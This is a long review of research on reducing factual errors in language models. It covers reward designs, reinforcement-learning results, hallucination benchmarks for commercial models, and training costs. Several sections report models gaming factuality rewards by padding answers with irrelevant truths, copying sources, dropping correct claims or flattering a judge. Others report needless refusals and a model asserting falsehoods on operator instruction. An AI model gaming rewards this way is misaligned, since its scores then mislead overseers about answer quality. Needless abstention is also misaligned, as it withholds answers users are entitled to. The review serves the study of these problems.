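The two PPO models wrote about the same number of true claims, so the conservative one improved by writing fewer false ones. Its answers on obscure subjects also became vaguer. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the fine-tuned model invented a small yellow dog named Sam. The conservative model described a series of short films featuring puppets, which is much closer, although *Sam and Friends* was a television show.

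### How models exploit factuality scores

Online reinforcement learning gives a model far more opportunity than DPO to find weaknesses in a score. One weakness follows from using a share. Suppose $F$ of an answer's $T$ claims are correct, and the model considers adding another that has a chance $p$ of being right. The expected share becomes $(F+p)/(T+1)$, which is higher than before only if

$$p > \frac{F}{T}.$$

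When a reward is based only on the share of claims that are correct, adding a claim to an answer with nine correct claims out of ten raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 90% likely to be correct. Leaving out doubtful claims raises the share, which raises the threshold for the next claim. Such a reward gives a higher score to an answer with a single safe claim than to a detailed one with a few errors. With Kang and colleagues' reward, the threshold stays at 60% however accurate the rest of the answer is.

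Researchers at Meta tried to prevent this in the first online method for long answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, define the reward as

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu B.$$

The first term is nearly the share of supported claims, and the second rewards detail. $B$ is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than the original model's answer to the same question, and 0 otherwise. This third term is meant to keep answers relevant.

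The researchers had Llama 4 write 7,000 questions like those real users ask. They used 3,000 to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on its own most accurate answers and the other 4,000 to train it with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Training | Share of claims supported | Supported / unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
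|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 / 22.1 | – |
| Supported share only | 69.7% | 30.0 / 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 / 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 / 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 / 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 / 17.0 | 45.7% |

When the share of supported claims was the only reward, the model wrote more supported claims than before rather than saying less, but some were irrelevant. Adding the reward for detail produced the best accuracy and the most detail so far, but also the lowest preference rate, because the model padded its answers with general truths. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he is an immigration attorney, said that details weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration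 law.

The relevance term largely fixed this problem, but accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with the first reward. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' main model uses the relevance term and sets the weight on detail to zero. A large weight on detail brought the problem back even with the relevance term.

DPO reached almost the same accuracy, 67.8%, but GPT-4o chose its answers over the original model's only 37.8% of the time. This doesn't establish that online training is better, because the DPO pairs were selected for accuracy and similar length without checking relevance. GPT-4o also chose the answers from GRPO without the relevance term less often than the original model's.

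*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) finds that models answering from supplied documents exploit rewards for faithfulness by copying sentences from their sources. The source always supports a copied sentence, but copying saves the reader little work. Common defences only change how models exploit the reward.

### Rewarding only answers without errors

A binary reward gives 1 point to an answer without errors and 0 to any other, so a model can't raise its score by padding an answer with safe facts. If it adds seven such facts to the Turing biography, the share of supported claims rises from three in seven to ten in 14, or 71%, but the biography still scores 0 because its errors remain.

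In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used such a reward to train Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on real user requests. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each request. During training, a larger Qwen model checked the whole answer for contradictions with passages from these pages, without splitting the answer into claims. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model. AlpacaEval tests general helpfulness, with a language model as the judge.

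| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| DPO on VeriScore | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| GRPO on VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| GRPO on the binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The binary reward led the model to drop mostly wrong claims, though about five of those left in each biography were still wrong.

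The reward itself gives the model no reason to keep correct claims. If each of 20 claims is 95% likely to be right and the errors are independent, the whole answer has only a 36% chance of being free of errors, and dropping any claim improves the odds. On short questions, "I don't know" gets the same reward as a correct answer, so the model does best to abstain unless it is 100% certain. The KL penalty keeps the model answering. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set the penalty's constant $\beta$ to 0.001 in one comparison, the model gave very short, uninformative answers, and raising it to 0.003 prevented this. The main run with the larger model used 0.001, so the right value probably differs between models. The researchers also stopped training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, which partly explains why those abilities survived.

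Three other rewards all led to less helpful answers: a binary score with a VeriScore threshold of 50%, the share of claims that the sources don't contradict, and a judge's rating from 0 to 10. The model exploited the second with true but less relevant statements and the third by adopting styles that the judge favoured. A binary score alone is therefore not enough to keep answers helpful, since the first of these rewards was also binary.

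Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the KL penalty with a different safeguard. An answer earned 1 point only if a judging model found support for every claim, and it lost up to 0.2 points for containing too little information and another 0.2 for formatting errors. The researchers used a variant of GRPO to train Qwen3-4B and MiMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, on short questions, open-ended questions made from trivia, and questions about long web texts.

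The table shows Qwen's results. The numbers of correct and wrong claims are calculated from the average number of claims and the share that were correct.

| Test | Share of claims correct | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies from memory | 29% → 76% | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Other topics from memory | 90% → 97% | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Answers from a supplied text | 84% → 93% | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

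Training clearly worked on biographies, where the model had been mostly wrong, although MiMo improved much less, from 19% to 27%. On the other two tests, Qwen lost about three correct claims for every wrong one it removed. The penalty for sparse answers was too small to prevent this. If each claim is 97% likely to be right, an answer with 20 claims has no errors 54% of the time, and one with five claims has none 86% of the time. Even after the full penalty of 0.2 points, the shorter answer earns more on average.

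Wang and colleagues tried two stronger incentives for detail. One gave a point when a judge found the answer more informative than the original model's. It hardly lengthened the answers, possibly because the original model's long answers contained so many errors that the judge preferred the short ones. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's answer. It made answers longer, but accuracy on all three tests was the lowest of any method they compared.

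The learned caution could also depend on the prompt. In a separate run, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the test prompts lacked this instruction, the model declined none of the unanswerable questions.

### Rewarding what an answer should contain

Counting claims rewards any true statement, however marginal. A checklist can instead reward the facts that belong in the answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build the checklist from what the model already knows. The original model answers each question eight times, and a checker compares the claims in those answers with Wikipedia. Supported claims that are important enough go on the checklist. The researchers also train a small model on the supported and refuted claims to estimate whether a claim is true, much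 as Kang and colleagues trained their conservative reward model on Llama's own answers.

During reinforcement learning, half of the factual reward comes from the truth model's average score. A quarter depends on how much of the checklist the answer covers, and the other quarter on how often the answer gets the listed facts right when it mentions them. Smaller terms reward general quality and discourage excessive length. No search takes place at this stage. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on questions from three collections. The table shows results for the 14-billion-parameter model. The middle columns come from LongWiki, a test based on Wikipedia articles, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target of 32, capped at 100%.

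| Factual reward | FActScore | LongWiki: share supported | LongWiki: recall | Preferred to original on another test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Truth model only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Both | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

Using the truth model alone produced the most accurate answers but cut recall almost by half. Adding the checklist restored recall but lost 17 of the 29 points of accuracy gained on LongWiki. The combination still improved both accuracy and recall over the original model. The checklist can't reward a fact that the model left out of all eight answers, so the method only helps the model include facts it can already produce.

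Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), whose group ran the 2025 experiments with Qwen3-4B and MiMo, built checklists from the question instead. In *From Refuse to Richness*, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash listed the points that a good answer to each question should cover, and a third model merged the lists. The paper compares several rewards on Qwen3-4B. In the table, "without errors" means that the judges found no unsupported sentence in the answer.

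| Reward | Answers without errors | Coverage of key points | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| No errors | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Key points only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

The combined reward gives 0.5 points for an answer without errors, up to 0.4 for covering key points and 0.1 for relevance. An answer with one error therefore keeps its points for coverage. This encourages the model to attempt more, but it also explains why most of the improvement in accuracy disappeared. The combined reward did better on a second model, a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The share of answers without errors rose from 20.6% to 38.2%, and coverage rose from 36.4% to 46.1%.

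Wen, Lou and colleagues use PPO and attach a reward to the end of each claim, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. The model being trained splits its own answers into claims and compares them with Wikipedia. It also rates how informative each claim is, so that refusals and very brief answers earn less.

Llama 3.1 8B's FActScore on biographies rose from 48.7% to 55.8% after training on 10,000 questions. The number of correct claims stayed close to 17, while the number of wrong claims fell from 12.5 to 11.0. But the models refused more often despite a reward for informativeness. The share of biography requests answered fell from 84% to 79% for Llama and from 73% to 59% for Qwen2.5-7B.

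### Independent reproduction

Most of these results come from the researchers who designed the rewards, and those researchers used different models, judges and tests. Amatya and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with five published methods, including FLAME and Meta's reward, and tested all the versions the same way. With two exceptions on long answers, none did significantly better than the original model. Two of the methods used rewards designed for short questions with a known answer, and the model trained with one of them, FAITH, answered long questions with a single word.

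This is weaker evidence against Meta's reward than it seems. Amatya and colleagues trained with it for 400 steps, a tenth of the published number, and adjusted only a small set of added weights. The reward barely rose. When they tried to repeat Meta's experiment, the share of supported claims in biographies increased only from 35.8% to 36.9%. A longer run might have done better. Amatya and colleagues did not test the binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues or the checklists of Li and colleagues.

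Under Meta's reward, 36% of biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant, and both FActScore and VeriScore count such claims as correct. When Amatya and colleagues removed them, the measured accuracy of every method that wrote long answers fell by 4 to 15 points. Changing the source of evidence, the judging model or the number of claims expected in a complete answer affected the results more than any of the five training methods did.

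## How cautious deployed models are, and what caution costs in answers

Training a model to abstain usually removes some correct answers along with the wrong ones. On CRAG, Wei and colleagues removed between five and ten wrong answers for every correct one they lost, but they used small models trained for the task. Tests of commercial products can measure the loss in models that people use, but seldom reveal its cause, because the makers rarely disclose which training step made a model more or less cautious. For example, the blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, summarizes Google's account of how it trained that model as the usual data sources and typical kinds of method.

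### What AA-Omniscience measures

The first version of AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues had an automated agent write the questions from authoritative sources and keep those that were hard for leading models. One question is which type of error JavaScript throws when a program uses the delete operator on "super.prop". The models have no search tool, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

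Another language model grades the answers. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is wrong. If $c$ answers are correct, $p$ partly correct and $i$ wrong, and the model abstains $a$ times, its net score is

$$\mathrm{OI} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

This scoring rule is the same as the ternary reward, with a one-point penalty for errors. A model that declined every question would score zero and would have placed fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. The best of those, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

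The results show what a product does at the limits of its knowledge. They don't measure how often it is wrong in everyday use, because the questions are much harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. Even on questions this hard, a user who doesn't ask the model to abstain may get more guesses than the test recorded.

Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 private questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped questions that had become too easy, added new ones and revised those that were ambiguous or had faulty answers. Net scores fell by an average of 2 points, but Gemini 4 Argon's score rose. Its AA hallucination rate fell from the 15% reported in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) to 4%, or from about 8 wrong answers per 100 questions to 2. This is possibly because a very cautious model makes few errors of its own, so faulty questions had caused many of its recorded errors.

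### Four models under different error costs

Artificial Analysis gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46 on version 1.1. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered 22% of the questions wrongly. It declined the other 10% or got them partly right. Its AA hallucination rate is 69%, because it answered wrongly on 22 of the 32 questions per 100 that it did not get fully right.

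The table gives the same breakdown for four models as of October 2026, based on further figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The last three columns show the score per 100 questions if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, three or nine. The counts are rounded, so the scores can be off by a few points.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
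|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 2 | −130 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 18 | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 53 | 43 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 46 | 42 | 30 |

Fable 5.1 is the most accurate of the four models and Argon the most cautious. Fable gives 20 more correct answers than Argon and 20 more wrong ones, so they tie if a correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses one. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable is clearly the better choice. With a penalty of three points, Fable scores barely more than a model that refuses every question, and with a penalty of nine it scores far less.

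Carbon has the highest score at penalties of one and three. It gives 10 fewer correct answers than Fable but 17 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher than Fable whenever the penalty for an error is more than about 0.6 times the reward for a correct answer. Argon overtakes Carbon only once the penalty passes a point between three and four times that reward. For most uses where errors matter at all, then, the best of these models falls between the most and least cautious.

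These scores describe the models as their makers configured them. An operator who can estimate Fable's confidence in each answer could withhold the doubtful ones, and might get more correct answers than Carbon gives at the same error rate. The table doesn't show how well that would work.

The newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have overtaken Fable 5.1 and now rank first and second on accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Astra has an AA hallucination rate of 59%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has one of 55%. If Astra's accuracy is about 68%, it gives roughly 19 wrong answers per 100 questions and leaves 13 without a full answer. It would then score 49, 11 and −103 at the three penalties, close to Opus 5.5 and well behind both Gemini models when the penalty is three points or more.

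### How caution has changed between models

The SimpleQA comparison that Kalai and colleagues published in 2025 is still the clearest case of models with similar accuracy but very different error rates. The table also shows three pairs of models that Artificial Analysis tested on the first version of AA-Omniscience. The figures for GPT-5.5 and some of those for Gemini 3.1 Pro come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, and those for the Fable models come from Artificial Analysis (2026). Wrong answers on AA-Omniscience are calculated from accuracy and the AA hallucination rate.

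| Earlier → later model | Test | Correct per 100 | Wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini → gpt-5-thinking-mini | SimpleQA | 24 → 22 | 75 → 26 |
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-6 Astra | AA-Omniscience | 57 → 63 | 37 → 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 4 Argon | AA-Omniscience | 55 → 50 | 23 → 8 |
| Claude Fable 5 → Fable 5.1 | AA-Omniscience | 65 → 67 | 22 → 24 |

On SimpleQA, the newer model abstained on 51 more questions per 100 than o4-mini but gave only 2 fewer correct answers. If o4-mini had abstained on 51 more questions chosen at random, it would have lost about 12 correct answers. The newer model still gave more wrong answers than correct ones, so a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good would have been slightly better off using neither model than using the newer one.

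GPT-6 Astra gave more correct answers than GPT-5.5 and about half as many wrong ones. It probably also has more factual knowledge, so it might have answered even more questions correctly if it had guessed as readily as GPT-5.5. The loss from caution is visible with Argon, which gave 5 fewer correct answers than Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15 fewer wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than a third as much harm as a correct answer does good.

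Fable 5.1 changed in the opposite direction, giving about 1.8 more correct answers and about 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Fable 5, which left the net score unchanged. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 also answers more often when uncertain, which raised its AA hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. The rate also rose from Argon to Carbon, and from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

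Those increases don't all mean the same thing. Carbon gave 10 more correct answers than Argon and about 3 more wrong ones, which is a net gain if the penalty for a wrong answer is at most three times the credit for a correct one. GPT-6.2 Astra's number of wrong answers may hardly have changed, because the AA rate can rise without any new errors. The rate can also make a weak model look better than it is. Claude 4.5 Haiku's rate was only 26% at the benchmark's launch, against 73% for Fable 5.1, but both models gave between 22 and 24 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Haiku gave only 16 correct answers compared with Fable's 67.

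### What the companies report

Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. Mythos 5.1 gives more correct and more wrong answers, and its net score is slightly lower. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 more often obeys an operator's instruction to assert something false when little harm seems likely. Rewarding well-judged abstention wouldn't prevent these false assertions, because they don't come from uncertainty.

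Anthropic's models can still be very cautious about obscure facts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, by hugobowne, reproduces the company's results for Claude Mythos Preview on ECLeKTic, a 12-language test with questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. Mythos Preview replied that it was unsure 55% of the time and was wrong 12% of the time, the lowest error rate of the models compared. That leaves about 33% correct, compared with 71% on AA-Omniscience.

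OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within about two hours. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%, so the newer model's rate went from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available models perform, and it kept changing the figure afterwards. An AA hallucination rate of about 50% for GPT-6 Astra is compatible with a figure of 2%, because the AA rate covers only hard questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

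OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged for factual errors. According to the Russian-language report *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* by bb.lv (2026), its individual claims were correct 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained only 3% fewer factual errors. Both can be true if GPT-5.5 made more claims per answer. OpenAI warned that these conversations do not represent ordinary use. Earlier models had also already failed in them, so a new model could do better on them than it does elsewhere.

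Google lists hallucinations among the general limitations of Gemini 4 Argon, though thezvi notes that it hallucinates less than earlier models. He also objects that Google compares Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. Since all three companies choose their own questions and baselines, their figures are of little use for comparing models across companies.

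### The case against caution

A refusal is needless if the model's chance of being right was above the threshold set by the penalty, which is 75% when a wrong answer loses three points. Tests of products count refusals but don't record what the model would have answered, so we can't tell how many of Argon's 50 refusals were needless. The small model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on logic puzzles withheld many answers that were worth giving.

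Caution is also easy to achieve without knowledge. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest AA hallucination rate in September 2026, at 1%. As its name indicates, it has about a billion parameters, far too few to store much of the knowledge the benchmark tests.

Jackson and colleagues limit their argument for penalties to factual knowledge. They say attempts that might not work are still useful in other tasks, such as coding new features. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails. A reader given a wrong date can find the error only by looking the date up, which removes most of the reason for asking the model.

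Companies also have commercial reasons to prefer models that answer. Leaderboards that count only accuracy favour guessing, and customers may not choose a model for its restraint. thezvi considers Argon a substantial advance for Google but is not tempted to use it instead of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. That judgement is about its general abilities, though, and other customers may care more about a low error rate.

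At least one prominent leaderboard now gives developers a reason to reduce guessing. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the firm's Intelligence Index, and 100% minus the AA hallucination rate makes up another 5%. On the October figures, these two components add about 10.3 points to Carbon's score, 9.6 to Argon's and 8.4 to Fable 5.1's. A two-point difference matters to developers because one point separated the top two models when Artificial Analysis launched this version of the index.

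Under this formula, the index can fall slightly when a model improves. Suppose Fable 5.1 correctly answered one of the 10 questions per 100 that it now leaves without a full answer, and changed nothing else. It would gain 0.10 index points for accuracy but lose 0.11 because wrong answers would make up a larger share of its failures (22 of 31 instead of 22 of 32). The net score avoids this by subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer.

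How much a user loses when a model abstains also depends on what happens next. If the model can search, it doesn't have to stop at "I don't know", and the user may lose only a few seconds. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates suit such systems, because they can pass on the questions they can't answer. A model that guesses confidently may never start the search. But searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as the HalluHard results showed.

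## What the training costs in computing, memory and labelling

Training is a one-time cost, unlike the correct answers that a cautious model withholds whenever people use it. The cost covers computing, enough memory to hold several models at once, and labels that mark answers as right or wrong. For long answers, the labels can cost far more than the computing, although critics of reinforcement learning usually complain about computing and memory.

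### Operations per token

A model with $N$ parameters performs about $2N$ operations to process one token in a forward pass, because each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to change each parameter and takes about twice as many operations, so supervised fine-tuning takes about $6N$ operations per token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) breaks the main algorithms down into such passes and gives formulas that can be used to calculate the totals.

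In PPO, the policy generates each token ($2N$). The frozen copy, the reward model and the value model each process it ($6N$ in total), and training updates the policy and the value model ($12N$), which adds up to $20N$ per token. GRPO has no value model. If a program grades the answers, GRPO needs only generation, the frozen copy's pass and one update, or $10N$. DPO skips generation and needs $8N$, but it processes two answers per question. The table's figures are for answers of $T$ tokens, with eight sampled per question in GRPO.

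| Method | Operations per token | Answers per question | Operations per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | $6N$ | 1 | $6NT$ |
| DPO | $8N$ | 2 | $16NT$ |
| PPO | $20N$ | 1 | $20NT$ |
| GRPO | $10N$ | 8 | $80NT$ |

GRPO takes half as much computation per token as PPO, but four times as much per question in this example. The count assumes that all the models are the same size and that each answer is used for one update. It leaves out the question's tokens, the computation needed to produce DPO's pairs, and attention, which relates each token to the text before it. For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, attention adds about 2% for a text of 1,000 tokens and 27% for one of 16,000.

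In practice, the amount of computation depends heavily on two of these assumptions, the size of the helper models and the length of the answers. OpenAI trained its largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, using a reward model and a value model of only 6 billion each, which reduces PPO's computation from $20N$ to little more than $10N$. If a model reasons for 2,000 tokens before it gives a ten-token answer, training on the full output takes about 200 times as much computation as training on the ten tokens alone.

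Grading can take more computation than updating the model. If a judge with 70 billion parameters processes every token that an 8-billion-parameter model generates, it performs 140 billion operations per token, compared with 48 billion for the update and 80 billion for all of GRPO without the judge. Grading can take much less computation if the judge skips the reasoning. For a 2,000-token response, a judge that processes only 300 tokens of instructions, question and final answer adds about a quarter to the computation.

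### Memory

With the usual training software, each parameter of a model in training takes up about 16 bytes: two for the parameter, two for the gradient used to update it and twelve for values the optimiser stores. A frozen model needs only two bytes per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB to train, as in supervised fine-tuning, and 14 GB to keep frozen. DPO and program-graded GRPO train one model and keep one frozen, which takes 126 GB. PPO trains two and keeps two frozen, which takes 252 GB. Storing activations during training takes additional memory.

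An A100, the GPU used in many of these experiments, has at most 80 GB of memory, so developers spread the training over several. *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023) measured the memory used per GPU for Llama 7B on a machine with eight A100s.

| Method | Memory per GPU | Of which models | Answers at once | Writing and scoring, per answer | Updating, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
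| Full PPO (estimate) | 220 GB | 112 GB | 1 | – | – |
| PPO with LoRA | 68 GB | 53 GB | 1 | 17.2 s | 1.5 s |
| Hydra-PPO | 71 GB | 16 GB | 4 | 4.9 s | 1.6 s |

Full PPO did not fit on the machine, so its figures are scaled up from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They agree fairly well with the byte count. On each GPU, four sets of parameters and two sets of gradients take 84 GB, and a one-eighth share of the optimiser state adds 21 GB.

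LoRA freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights, which removes nearly all the gradients and optimiser records, but four copies of the model remain in memory. Hydra-PPO, proposed by Santacroce and colleagues, keeps one copy and switches between two sets of added weights, one for the policy and one for the value model. With both sets off, the same copy serves as the frozen model and the reward model.

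Hydra-PPO frees enough memory for the GPU to handle four answers at once, which cuts the time per answer by 65%. On average, GPT-4 rated the 7-billion-parameter model trained with Hydra-PPO above the LoRA version, but it rated the LoRA version higher at 1.3 billion parameters. These comparisons measured general quality, so they don't show how either method affects factual errors.

### Why writing the answers takes most of the time

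Writing the answers accounts for only a tenth of PPO's operations, $2N$ out of $20N$. But *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took about 80% of the running time when PPO was used to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on A100 GPUs. By the count above, an operation spent on writing took, on average, about 36 times as long as one spent on the rest of the training.

The policy generates one token at a time because each depends on the ones before it. For every token, the GPU loads all the model's parameters from memory and does very little arithmetic with them. A model that processes a finished answer can handle all its tokens together, so the GPU loads the parameters once for hundreds of tokens. Handling several answers at once also uses each load for more tokens, which is why Hydra-PPO's spare memory saved so much time.

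Hu and colleagues put the four models on separate GPUs and used faster software to generate text. Generation then took between 47% and 61% of the time for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Overall, training ran 1.8 to 2.5 times as fast as with a tuned version of DeepSpeed-Chat, an earlier system.

Answers of unequal length also cause delays, because a few long ones hold up the whole batch while the reward model sits idle. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *OPPO* that GPUs ran at less than 40% of capacity during generation. Their system sends each answer to the reward model in pieces, so that the reward model can start processing it before the policy has finished generating it. The system also starts a few more answers than it needs, updates the policy as soon as enough are complete, and carries the rest over to the next step.

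OPPO ran 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast as the PPO implementation in TRL, a widely used library, and reached the same reward. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on eight H200 GPUs, one task took 2,300 minutes instead of 4,300, a saving of about 270 GPU-hours. This speed-up can't be multiplied by OpenRLHF's, because the two systems remove some of the same idle time and their developers compared them with different baselines.

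Developers can remove only some of the waiting. When Yan and colleagues trained a model on answers from several steps earlier, it learned more slowly and ended up worse.

### The size of real training runs

Reinforcement learning once took up a very small share of the computing used to train a language model. Ouyang and colleagues report computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, supervised fine-tuning of the largest InstructGPT took 4.9, and its PPO training took 60. PPO therefore used about 12 times as much computing as the fine-tuning but less than 2% as much as the pretraining.

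That proportion no longer describes leading models. Besta and colleagues write that training the best reasoning models takes millions of GPU-hours, and that OpenAI increased the computing for reinforcement learning a further tenfold when it developed o3. Most of the effort behind such models goes into reasoning rather than avoiding factual errors. A company already funding such a run can make its model more cautious at little extra cost, because giving "I don't know" zero points instead of −1 requires no additional computing. The change does require factual questions in the training set and a grader that recognises an abstention.

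Research on factual errors uses much smaller runs. Wei and colleagues trained their models on eight H100 GPUs, but they report neither the hours nor how many answers GRPO sampled per question, so readers cannot calculate the total computing from the paper. They also searched over three batch sizes, six learning rates and one to three passes through the data. Trying every combination would take 54 runs, so finding good settings may have used far more computing than training the final model.

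Hu and colleagues' timings allow a rough estimate of the missing figure. At their speed, PPO on 80,000 prompts would take about 160 GPU-hours for a 7-billion-parameter model and 3,100 for a 70-billion-parameter model. If a GPU-hour costs two dollars, these runs would cost about $330 and $6,200.

### The price of a truth label

Srivastava and Aggarwal note that AI feedback makes labelling much cheaper but doesn't reduce the computing PPO needs. For factual errors, the saving on labels matters more, because checking a fact takes a person much longer than choosing which of two answers they prefer.

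Labelling time depends on the task. In *MUCH* (2025), a test set of claims in several languages, people labelled about 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators in Japan read up to ten web pages per claim and recorded the passage that settled it. They needed about three minutes per label, and 294 hours for three labels on each of 1,952 claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), people split a document into claims and found the evidence themselves. One document of about 400 words took more than four hours, mostly spent looking for evidence.

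Suppose a training run produces 80,000 long answers with 30 claims each. At three minutes per claim, one person would need 120,000 hours to check them all.

Automatic checkers are far cheaper. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three of them on 786 claims from biographies, using the majority view of three people with internet access as the correct answer. FActScore uses one Wikipedia page. SAFE (2024) makes five web searches per claim. BAFE, their own method, checks Wikipedia first and makes one web search for each claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. The last column applies their prices to the 80,000 answers.

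| Checker | Agreement with people | Minutes per answer | Price per answer | Price for 80,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | 0.7 | 2.1 cents | 1,680 dollars |
| BAFE | 89% | 7.2 | 6.7 cents | 5,360 dollars |
| SAFE | 84% | 28.7 | 49.3 cents | 39,440 dollars |

On these figures, checking the answers costs 5 to 120 times as much as the 330 dollars of computing for the 7-billion-parameter model. A developer can shorten the waiting time by checking many answers in parallel.

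More searching did not make the checker more accurate. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same pages, and that the short extracts from search results sometimes misled the judging model. They were testing their own method on one kind of text, so BAFE's lead over SAFE may not hold elsewhere. SAFE's high price is more certain, because it follows from the number of searches.

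Paying people to label answers instead may not improve accuracy. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that AI annotators with fact-checking tools agreed with the correct labels on long factual answers more often than human annotators did. However, changing the prompt and the method of extracting the answer raised GPT-4o's agreement without tools from 63% to 78%. A developer therefore still needs some careful human labels to check the automatic ones.

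Some training methods for long answers avoid most of this expense. Chen, Asai and colleagues collected the web pages before training, and Li and colleagues trained a small model to judge the claims.

### Internal probes as a cheap reward

Probes extend the second idea by reading information from a model's activations, which takes almost no computation. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used this information as the reward for training Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

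The model writes a long answer. One probe finds the specific claims in it, such as names, dates and figures, and a second estimates which of them are false. Each suspect claim then goes back to the model in a separate prompt, and the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and their scores are the main part of the reward. The probes are small neural networks, somewhat more complex than a linear probe.

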